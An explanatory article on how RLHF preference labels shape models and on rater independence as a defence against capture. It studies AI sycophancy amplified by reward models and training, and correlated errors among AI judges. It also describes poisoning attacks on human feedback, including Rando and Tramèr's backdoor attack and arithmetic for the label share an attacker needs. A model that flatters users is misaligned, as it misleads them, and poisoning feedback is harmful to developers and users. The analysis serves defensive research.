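# Rater independence as a defense against capture of human feedback

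## How do human ratings train a model, and how could someone capture them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers pay raters, whom some papers call labelers or annotators, to compare a model's responses, and then use those judgments to change the model's behaviour. Some developers also collect judgments from ordinary users. Anyone who controlled enough of this feedback could push the model towards their own aims, which is known as capture. One proposed defence is rater independence, which means drawing raters from different places, organisations and social circles so that no single party can direct or mislead many of them at once. How much protection that gives depends partly on how a single judgment affects the model.

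### From a rater's choice to a changed model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) divides the usual RLHF procedure into three phases. First, the developer fine-tunes a language model on good example responses. Second, that model writes two responses to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the developer trains a separate reward model on many such picks. Third, the developer uses the reward model's scores to train the original model further.

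Take a prompt that asks how to treat a minor burn. Response A recommends cool running water and response B recommends butter. A rater picks A, and the record of that choice is one preference label. The reward model has to turn thousands of these records into a score for any response, including responses that no rater ever saw. It usually does so through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula that converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

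$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same chance, since it depends only on the difference between the scores.

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels. Each label pushes on the gap with a force equal to the probability the formula gave to the opposite choice. At a gap of 1, a label for A widens the gap with a force of 0.27, while a label for B narrows it with a force of 0.73. The gap stays at 1 when 73% of the labels favour A, because the forces then balance. A false label that contradicts a sound score therefore pushes harder than an honest label that confirms it.

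In the final phase, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the main model (the "policy") to earn high scores without drifting too far from where it started. A constant, β, sets how strongly drifting is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result, which multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β at 0.5, if A scores 1 point higher than B, training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^2$, about 7.4.

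Suppose that a tenth of the raters who see such comparisons always pick B, whatever they believe. The share of labels for A drops from 73% to 66%, the fitted gap falls from 1 to about 0.65, and the multiplier halves from 7.4 to 3.7. To make the reward model favour butter, these raters would need to supply about 32% of the labels. This arithmetic illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate the danger, because real reward models do not fit every pair of responses this exactly and real attackers need not spread their labels evenly.

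Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. It inverts the closed-form result to express a response's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability at the start of training. The developer can then use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the main model directly to the preference labels, without reinforcement learning.

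### Who stands between developer and rater

A developer can employ its own raters, but it usually hires a vendor, a company that recruits and manages them. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer and vendor agree on detailed written instructions, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches. A six-week contract for about $500,000 counts as small. Lambert also reports that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver promised data until the customer threatened legal or financial action, so a developer cannot assume it knows what it has bought.

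*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors working on real ChatGPT conversations in one of several OpenAI projects. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. The workforce of some OpenAI projects exceeds ten thousand, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). The same article describes reviewers, also contractors, who check other contractors' work and look for people who use a chatbot to do their rating. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review, and Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors help improve its training data.

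Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (科技迷M, 2026) follows another Mercor worker, who goes by Katya. Mercor used AI to interview her, had her install monitoring software and added her to a Slack channel with several hundred others. Their work then went to reviewers. Managers called the developer only "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week.

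The same firm supplies competing developers. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, an article on Mercor's finances, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its main customers and reports that about 91% of its revenue comes from model developers. Although thirty thousand people do the work, one management recruits them, passes on their instructions and decides whose work to keep, and its decisions affect several of the leading models.

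AI judges now do part of this work. A language model compares the two responses and issues the preference label. In an early case, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), human raters labeled for helpfulness and a model labeled for harmlessness. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes a growing reliance on AI judges because human labels are expensive. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that academic tests find the two comparable, while the leading developers still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. Spending on human work also suggests that developers still value it. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, though that sum also covers evaluation and the writing of test criteria.

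Replacing all human raters with AI judges would not remove the problem of capture. *Too Good to Be Real?* lists known biases of AI judges, including a preference for long answers and for text from their own model family. A single judge used for a million comparisons has the same biases in all of them, and whoever writes its instructions influences every label.

### One person per comparison

Anthropic's first large dataset, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is still the best public record of how a developer gathered human labels. It holds roughly 160,000 comparisons. A rater wrote a message to the model, saw two responses, chose one and continued the conversation from there. The same person therefore wrote the prompt and chose between the responses, and no second rater judged the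 pair. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out that splitting these two jobs would make the data more robust. Splitting them is awkward in a live conversation, because it cannot continue until someone has chosen a response.

Anthropic tried having raters review one another's conversations. Agreement between author and reviewer was a poor guide to quality, partly because reviewers disagreed more with raters who raised harder subjects. The company spot-checked how well raters wrote instead of filtering them by agreement.

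The only protection against a bad label was therefore averaging it with other people's labels on similar prompts. This can work well for common questions, but it works badly on topics where few others have labelled anything, and a rater who writes the prompts can choose those topics. In Rando and Tramèr's simulated attack on this dataset, controlling 0.5% of the preference data cut a reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful responses from 75% to 44% on prompts that the attacker had prepared for.

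One person could easily have reached half a percent. When Anthropic first reviewed its raters, about 20 of them had produced some 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. A dishonest rater would not have stood out, either. Bai and colleagues found that raters agreed with Anthropic's own researchers on only about 63% of comparisons, where random choice would give 50%. If a typical rater had reversed one label in ten, their agreement would have fallen to about 60%, a drop no larger than the sampling error in a check of 320 comparisons, roughly the number the researchers used.

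### Noise, bias and manipulation

Capture occurs when one party controls enough of the feedback to move the trained model towards that party's aims. Bad labels also have other causes, and a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

Careless noise comes from raters who hurry, guess or misunderstand the task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, drew on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had too little training for, and more than half of those who worked to time estimates said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. The survey is small and comes from organisations that campaign on these conditions, but the pressures it describes could plausibly lead raters to guess. Random labels do limited harm. In the burn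 example, 30% of raters choosing at random would shrink the gap about as much as 10% always choosing butter, and random choices would erase the gap only if every rater made them.

Shared bias is an error that many raters make in the same direction without contact with each other. Bai and colleagues noticed that their raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work, apparently because few people checked them. According to Lambert, flattery and length also win responses undeserved votes. Adding more raters of the same kind does not help, since it only increases confidence in the wrong answer.

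In coordinated manipulation, a person or group chooses labels to serve a purpose. They can label every ordinary comparison accurately and give false labels on only one subject, so checks on average quality may miss the manipulation. They can also exploit the other two problems, noise and bias, because false labels are harder to spot in noisy data and a known bias shows which false answers will look natural.

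Several parties could have a motive to capture human ratings. The table shows what each would control and whether there are public reports of an attempt to change a model this way.

| Party | What it would control | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | That person's own labels | Documented: a contractor described deliberate sabotage to Cox |
| A ring of accounts | Labels that appear to come from many people | Hypothetical as a way to steer a model |
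| A vendor's management | Recruitment, instructions, review and delivery | Hypothetical |
| A state | Raters or vendors within its legal or covert reach | Hypothetical |
| A rival developer | Raters it bribes, or a vendor both companies use | Hypothetical |
| A user campaign | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, or users' choices between two responses | Hypothetical as a way to capture preference training |

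In the documented case, a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. The contractor noted that hundreds of others were rating the same kind of material and said, "I'm not sure how much of a difference it actually makes." Nobody measured the effect. The contractor sabotaged the ratings without any larger plan, which falls well short of capture.

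The vendor Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack in March 2026, and 茄子 relays a report that Meta suspended its work with the firm as a result. There is no sign that anyone altered labels. How much influence a user campaign could have depends on the product. Lambert notes that some applications train on their users' choices, while others use them only to compare models.

The lack of recorded attempts by the other parties is weak evidence that they have not tried. OpenAI's contractors may not talk to the press, raters may not know whose model they are working on, and Lambert counts the collection of human preference data among the most opaque parts of the process. A successful attempt would also be hard to detect, because outsiders would see only a model with slightly odd opinions.

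### Three kinds of independence

Anthropic's 2022 dataset also shows what it would mean for raters to be independent, mostly by falling short of it.

Geographic independence means that raters live in different countries or regions, under different governments and media. Anthropic recruited its raters from the United States only, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It had tried international workers and found lower quality in spot-checks, though it did not study this systematically.

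Organisational independence requires raters to answer to different employers, vendors or platforms. Anthropic used raters from two platforms, Mechanical Turk and the freelance marketplace Upwork. But Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of the data, so anyone able to direct them would have had little need to direct the Upwork workers too.

Social independence means that raters do not know one another, take cues from one another or follow the same informal leaders. Anthropic instead invited its preferred raters into a shared Slack channel, where staff gave daily guidance and discussed difficult cases with the group. The channel helped raters report faults and slow models that were costing them pay, but it also allowed one persuasive message to reach the people who produced most of the data within minutes.

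## Why would independent raters be harder to mislead?

The mathematical case for independent raters comes from the theory of voting. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right when each of its members may be wrong. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that one voter's success or failure has no bearing on another's. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. (The group must have an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

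Suppose that nine raters compare the two responses about treating a burn, and that each has a 70% chance of picking the right one. The majority is right if at least five of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{9-k} \approx 0.90$$

Three such raters would reach 78%, and 25 would reach 98%. Someone who wanted the group to choose butter would have to fool at least five people separately.

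The same arithmetic makes a majority less accurate than a single rater when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has only a 30% chance of being right, a majority of nine is right about 10% of the time. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. There is one for burns, but perhaps not for which of two poems is better. On a matter of taste, averaging many labels only estimates what these raters like. Independence makes that estimate more precise but doesn't make the raters representative of anyone else.

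### Why separate raters still err together

Raters who work alone can still share a bias, because they read the same instructions, look things up on the same websites and use the same language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes, and they usually make people right or wrong together.

Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on three out of four questions, but only 10% of the time on the fourth because of a popular myth. Each rater's overall accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of nine is right only about 75% of the time, instead of the 90% it would reach if each rater were 70% accurate on every question. A majority of nine thousand does no better, because most of the extra raters vote for the myth on the fourth question. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the jury theorem that allows for this problem. In it, large crowds are fallible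 but still do better than small groups.

The common cause can also be a person. In a model that Boland, Proschan and Tong published in 1989, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π², because the leader links them only when both voters copy. If raters copy a leader 30% of the time, the correlation is 0.09, so a leader can have a good deal of influence even when the correlation looks negligible.

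If nine raters with 70% accuracy each copy such a leader half the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. As the group grows, this eventually falls to 70%, the leader's own accuracy, because only 35% of raters vote correctly when the leader is wrong. By Karge's bound, a large enough group of raters this accurate can outvote a mistaken leader as long as each rater copies the leader less than about 29% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.08.

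Later theorists replaced Condorcet's assumption of independence with limits on how strongly votes may be correlated. Braha and de Aguiar (2026) review this work in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*. Ladha (1992) derived conditions, in terms of average accuracy and overall dependence, under which a majority is still more likely to be right than its average member. He also found that negative correlation helps. If one group of raters tends to overrate long answers and another tends to underrate them, their mistakes partly cancel. Ladha (1993) modelled votes that share a source of information and found that the majority keeps its advantage over a single voter, though this advantage shrinks as correlation rises. Pivato (2017) showed that very large groups can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows, as can happen when people influence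 only those near them.

Braha and de Aguiar's own simulations fit that result. Networks with a few highly connected hubs produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mostly influenced their neighbours. Anthropic's Slack channel for its preferred raters looks more like a hub.

### Counting the effective number of raters

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. A simple formula gives that number when all raters are equally correlated.

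Let each rater's judgment have variance σ², and let any two judgments have correlation ρ. The average of n judgments then has a variance made up of n individual variances and n(n−1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², all divided by n²:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

With independent raters the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of raters:

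$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With ρ at 0.1, ten raters are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred to 9.2 and a thousand to 9.9. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) inverts the formula to find how many correlated judgments would match a given number of independent ones. At the same correlation, it takes 81 raters to match nine independent ones, and no number of raters can match ten.

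Repeated ratings from a single AI model quickly approach this ceiling. In tests reported in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the model with the most strongly correlated ratings were worth 1.116 independent ones, and twenty would be worth 1.123.

The effective number measures how precise an average is and is only a rough guide to how often a majority is right. In the opinion-leader example, a copying rate of one half gives a correlation of 0.25, so nine raters have an effective number of three. A majority of three independent raters would be right 78% of the time, but a majority of the nine who follow a leader would be right 75% of the time. Braha and de Aguiar credit Kaniovski (2010) with the general point that groups with the same individual accuracy and pairwise correlation can have very different majority accuracies.

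Real raters work in clusters, such as vendors or offices, and judge more like their colleagues than like strangers. Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike judgments are within a group than across groups. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, take 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with ρ at 0.1 inside each group. Dividing 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, leaves about 48 effective raters. They chose this value of ρ for illustration because they found no direct measurement of it among RLHF raters. The table extends their example to other group sizes.

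| Arrangement of 1,000 raters | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| One group of 1,000 | 10 |
| 5 groups of 200 | 48 |
| 20 groups of 50 | 169 |
| 100 groups of 10 | 526 |
| 1,000 unconnected people | 1,000 |

Each group of 200 is already close to its ceiling of ten. Doubling all five groups would raise the total only from 48 to 49, but hiring the same number of people in five new groups would raise it to 96. A developer who wants more information should therefore add new groups before adding people to existing ones.

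However, the table assumes that the judgments of raters in different groups are uncorrelated. A small correlation across the whole workforce can matter more than a large one within each group. If judgments from different groups had a correlation of just 0.02, perhaps because everyone reads the same instructions, the hundred groups of ten would be equivalent to 46 independent raters instead of 526.

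### Averaging does not remove a shared shift

The effective number measures how much random error averaging removes. A shift in one direction is a different problem. Suppose that a share $p_0$ of labels would normally favour response A, and that some influence raises the chance of choosing A by δ in a fraction f of the labels. The average becomes:

$$(1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0+\delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

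The correlation ρ does not appear in the result. The average moves by fδ whether the affected labels come from close colleagues or from people who have never met.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this argument to explore psychological strain as one possible influence on raters, though the algebra would be the same for a misleading instruction or a bribe. They hypothesize that raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions may start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Most of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderation rather than preference rating, and nobody has shown that strain changed any model.

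In one of their examples the influence affects 20% of labels and shifts each by 15 percentage points, so the average moves by three. If raters would otherwise have split evenly, 53% now choose A. A reward model that fits these labels exactly through the Bradley-Terry formula gives A an advantage of:

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} - \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 0.12$$

The final phase of training then multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where β is the drift penalty. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give either response. With β at 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 1.27, and A's share of the two responses goes from 50% to 56%. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3 and A's share reaches 77%, so a three-point change in the labels produces a 27-point change in A's share.

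The same shift reduces the reward gap more when honest raters mostly agree. If 90% of labels favour the sound answer and an influence lowers that share to 87%, the gap shrinks by 0.30, about two and a half times as much as in the evenly split case.

These figures assume an ideal fit and ideal optimisation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk leave open how large the effect is in practice. The general mechanism has better support. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed how raters' preference for agreement can create a gap in reward that training then amplifies. Such gaps were common in their computational experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. They propose adding a penalty for agreement to the reward. This corrects a bias whose direction the developer already knows, whereas a hidden captor would try to conceal the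 direction.

Independent errors make a shift easier to detect. With 1,000 independent raters, the standard error of the share choosing A is about 1.6 percentage points, and a three-point shift is nearly twice that. With 48 effective raters, the standard error is about 7 points, so the same shift would be hard to distinguish from random variation. The developer also needs a trustworthy basis for comparison. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a test set labelled by the same affected raters would contain the same shift, so the reward model would appear accurate.

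### Independent errors and independent control

Independence can still protect the average if it keeps f small, meaning that any one influence reaches only a few raters. Whether it does depends on who or what can reach the raters, and their past errors may be weak evidence of that. It therefore helps to separate two properties that are often both called "independence".

Raters have independent errors when one rater's mistake on an item does not make another's more likely. This reduces noise and raises the effective number of raters. They have independence of control when no single employer, government, account seller or group can direct many of them at once, which limits how many labels any one party can change.

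Raters can make independent errors even when one party controls them all. A vendor might hire 1,000 strangers in forty countries who work alone and make unrelated mistakes on ordinary comparisons. If a manager then tells all of them to prefer responses that flatter a certain company, the manager can influence every label on that subject, and the low correlation measured the week before would not have revealed this risk. Even the labels on that subject might show no correlation. If the instruction always favours the same side and each rater independently decides whether to obey, more labels will be false, but the remaining variation between raters will still be random. Mercor's workforce could be in this position, however varied its members' backgrounds.

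Separate ownership limits how many votes any one company can direct, but raters with different owners can still make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI judges from seven developers, with at most two from each. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and answers were scored against the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and the roughly 94% predicted if their errors had been independent. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

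If ten unrelated firms each supplied a tenth of the labels, someone who bought one firm would control only that tenth. But if the human raters at all ten firms rewarded web links without opening them, adding links could raise an answer's ratings at every firm.

Splitting a workforce into many separate organisations may improve both properties, which makes them easy to confuse. A captor who controls one of five equal vendors can direct 20% of the labels, but controlling one of a hundred gives them only 1%. These limits hold only if each vendor receives a random mix of prompts. If a developer sends all its medical questions to one specialist vendor, whoever controls that vendor controls every medical label.

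## How often do raters make the same mistakes?

Nobody has published a direct measurement of the intraclass correlation among RLHF raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe it as an open empirical question, so any estimate of the effective number of human raters rests on an assumed correlation. The nearest evidence is indirect. Researchers have reported how often preference raters agree and found biases that recur in the data those raters produce. They have also measured how often AI judges err together, which is easier because every judge can evaluate every item.

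### Agreement is not accuracy or independence

Two people who compare the same pair of AI responses usually agree 60–75% of the time, according to *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically. The paper's three raters agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs. All three were PhD students and native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science, so they probably had similar ideas of a good answer.

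Raters disagree partly because individuals are inconsistent. In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. They kept 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. The sample is small, with a standard error of at least five percentage points. Still, if people often reverse themselves, much of the disagreement between raters is random, and averaging removes it.

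Published agreement figures also depend on which samples researchers discard. The small group of PhD students who labelled data for *Omni-Reward* (2025) had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The project dropped 15% of its samples because the students could not agree on a preferred response.

Lopsided labels can make raw agreement almost meaningless. In a quality check for *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but an annotator who accepts everything would have matched the second one that often without reading a word. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, from the observed agreement, $p_o$:

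$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.995 - 0.995}{1 - 0.995} = 0$$

Even a high kappa leaves open whether the raters are right and whether they err independently. Suppose that two raters choose between a right and a wrong response, that each is right with probability $a$, and that their errors have correlation φ. They disagree with probability $2a(1-a)(1-\varphi)$, so:

$$P(\text{agree}) = 1 - 2a(1-a)(1-\varphi)$$

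Very different pairs of raters can therefore agree 80% of the time. The last column of the table shows the limit on the effective number of raters if a developer kept adding more of the same kind.

| Accuracy of each rater | Correlation of errors | Ceiling on effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0 | None |
| 80% | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 1.9 |

The raters in the last row are wrong most of the time, perhaps because they all believe the same myth or follow the same dishonest instruction. A developer who checked only agreement could not tell them from the raters in the first row. Colluding raters could even score higher on agreement than honest ones, since they can give the same answer on every item.

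An intraclass correlation calculated from raw ratings has the same ambiguity. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, asked three fluent Bangla speakers to rate how well emojis chosen by eight AI models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Every rater judged every combination, for a total of 6,960 ratings. The intraclass correlation for a single rating was 0.116, which is only coincidentally close to the 0.1 that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk assumed for errors within a group. A low correlation between errors is desirable, but the low value in the emoji study is a problem because it means that the raters barely agreed on which emojis were better.

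Sadab and Sakhawat estimated that ranking the eight models reliably would take 27 raters, and that three raters would not be enough however many sentences were added. More raters are needed because adding items cannot average out differences in what individual raters like. That reason may also apply to ordinary preference labelling, but the number 27 does not, because the task is very different.

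### Biases that many raters share

A shared bias can show up in a dataset even when each comparison has only one label. If raters tend to reward some feature of a response, that feature will appear more often in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones.

The most closely studied bias is sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user's views. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for it in three public datasets. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. An AI grader scored how agreeable each response was, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. On a separate set of examples, the grader's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

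The table compares the preferred response in each pair with the other response. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who judged | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 dataset | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
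| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

When the responses in a pair from Anthropic's dataset differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. The remaining pairs were ties. Raters were often right to choose the more agreeable response. On valid factual claims, where agreeing is correct, the gap was 14.5 points.

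The last column is the better test of sycophancy, and its results differ between datasets. Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured responses that went along with users who were in the wrong, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured those that pushed back. If all raters shared a bias, it should have appeared in all three datasets. Its absence from one suggests that the choice of raters and instructions matters a good deal, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue. But the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the raters.

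Raters also tend to forgive a single error in a mostly correct text. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of AI-written summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful to a source document. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Five AI models checked the summaries sentence by sentence. In one collection, all five flagged the same sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful; in the others, it was between 2% and 14%. An annotator then reviewed a sample of 78 flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were wrong.

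This error matters for capture because it is always in the same direction. Raters who skim long answers in the same way will miss the same false sentence, so asking a second skimmer adds little.

A minority of raters can produce a preference for length that looks equally universal in averages. In the emoji study, one rater gave an extra 0.33 points on a five-point scale for each additional emoji, another gave 0.09, and the third showed no clear preference. One person accounted for most of the panel's preference for longer outputs. Three raters are too few to show how common this is, but the result shows that a bias in pooled data need not be an error that most raters make.

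### What reward models do with these biases

A reward model can exaggerate a bias in its training data or pick up one that raters barely have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote responses so that the two versions in a pair differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided each pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same open dataset, then scored the pairs.

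Averaged over the five features, the correlation with human choices was −0.12, so people slightly disliked the altered versions. The correlation with a reward model's choices was +0.36. The features differed, though:

- **Vagueness and jargon:** The reward models amplified these. They favoured the vague or jargon-filled version far more often than people did, and contradicted the human majority on more than half of the pairs.
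- **List formatting:** The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.
- **Sycophancy:** The models favoured flattering responses about as often as people did. They often did so on different pairs, however, and contradicted the majority about 40% of the time.
- **Length:** The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and again often disagreed with people.

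The training data may explain part of this. When only one of two responses contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models learn general rules from such slight imbalances. The rewritten pairs also made each feature unusually obvious, which may have put people off more than ordinary jargon would. Either way, a biased reward model is weak evidence that its raters were equally biased.

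The final phase of training can enlarge the bias again. Shapira and colleagues show that this phase cannot create a preference for agreement that the reward lacks, and that the increase depends on how undecided the original model was. If a share $p$ of its answers to a prompt are sycophantic, and these earn $\Delta r$ more reward on average than the others, light training raises that share by approximately:

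$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta r}{\beta}$$

With the reward gap of 0.12 and drift penalty β of 0.5 from the earlier example, a model that was sycophantic half the time again becomes sycophantic 56% of the time, while one that started at 2% rises only to about 2.5%. Shared rater errors therefore do the most damage on questions where the model does not already strongly favor one answer.

### AI judges err together

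Kohli had nine AI judges classify the same 1,000 items and counted the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer to each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones.

If the nine judges had erred independently, two to four of them would have been wrong on most items, and all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one. Instead, all nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, an error rate of 9.1%. Kohli puts the rate for independent judges of the same accuracy at about 0.02%. A developer who kept only unanimous labels to get a clean dataset would have accepted roughly one wrong label in every eleven.

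Item difficulty explains little of this correlation. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, which preserved the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between judges. The average correlation fell to 0.06. Rewording the prompt left the effective number of judges almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

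The human majority in the main test could be wrong, in which case the judges' shared "errors" would be correct answers. Kohli therefore repeated the test on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with predetermined right answers and a task much closer to preference labelling. The nine judges were worth 1.99 votes there. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time.

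In Kohli's data, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The usual advice for getting more independent errors, as in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), is to combine different model families and vary the prompts, but this would have gained little here.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random choice. Models from the same company were somewhat more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Agreement also rose with the accuracy of the two models, even when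 they came from different developers.

Better models may therefore make the problem worse, though they will make fewer errors in total. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found results consistent with this. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

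Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own developer, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A judge that supplies preference labels would presumably also favor answers that repeat its own mistakes.

Asking one model repeatedly gives even less variety. For *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, researchers at Google had seven open models judge 250 answers ten times each under three different prompts. On the main set, the correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. On a harder set, even unlimited repetition would have been worth fewer than four independent ratings in the best case. The models were fairly small, with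 at most 32 billion parameters, but size made no apparent difference within that range.

### Are people any better?

Kohli also estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to 5.8 independent ones on the main dataset, and to 4.8 and 4.0 on two others. Applying the same formula to these figures gives error correlations between 0.08 and 0.16, well below the 0.39 for AI judges.

The comparison makes human raters look more independent than they are, because Kohli had no record of which labels came from the same person. For each item, the analysis drew ten labels from the pooled answers of all 100 annotators. If 60 had chosen the right answer, each draw had a 60% chance of being right, regardless of the other nine. The labels could therefore be correlated only because some items are harder than others. Pooling removes any correlation caused by links between particular raters, such as a common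 employer, a group chat or a persuasive colleague.

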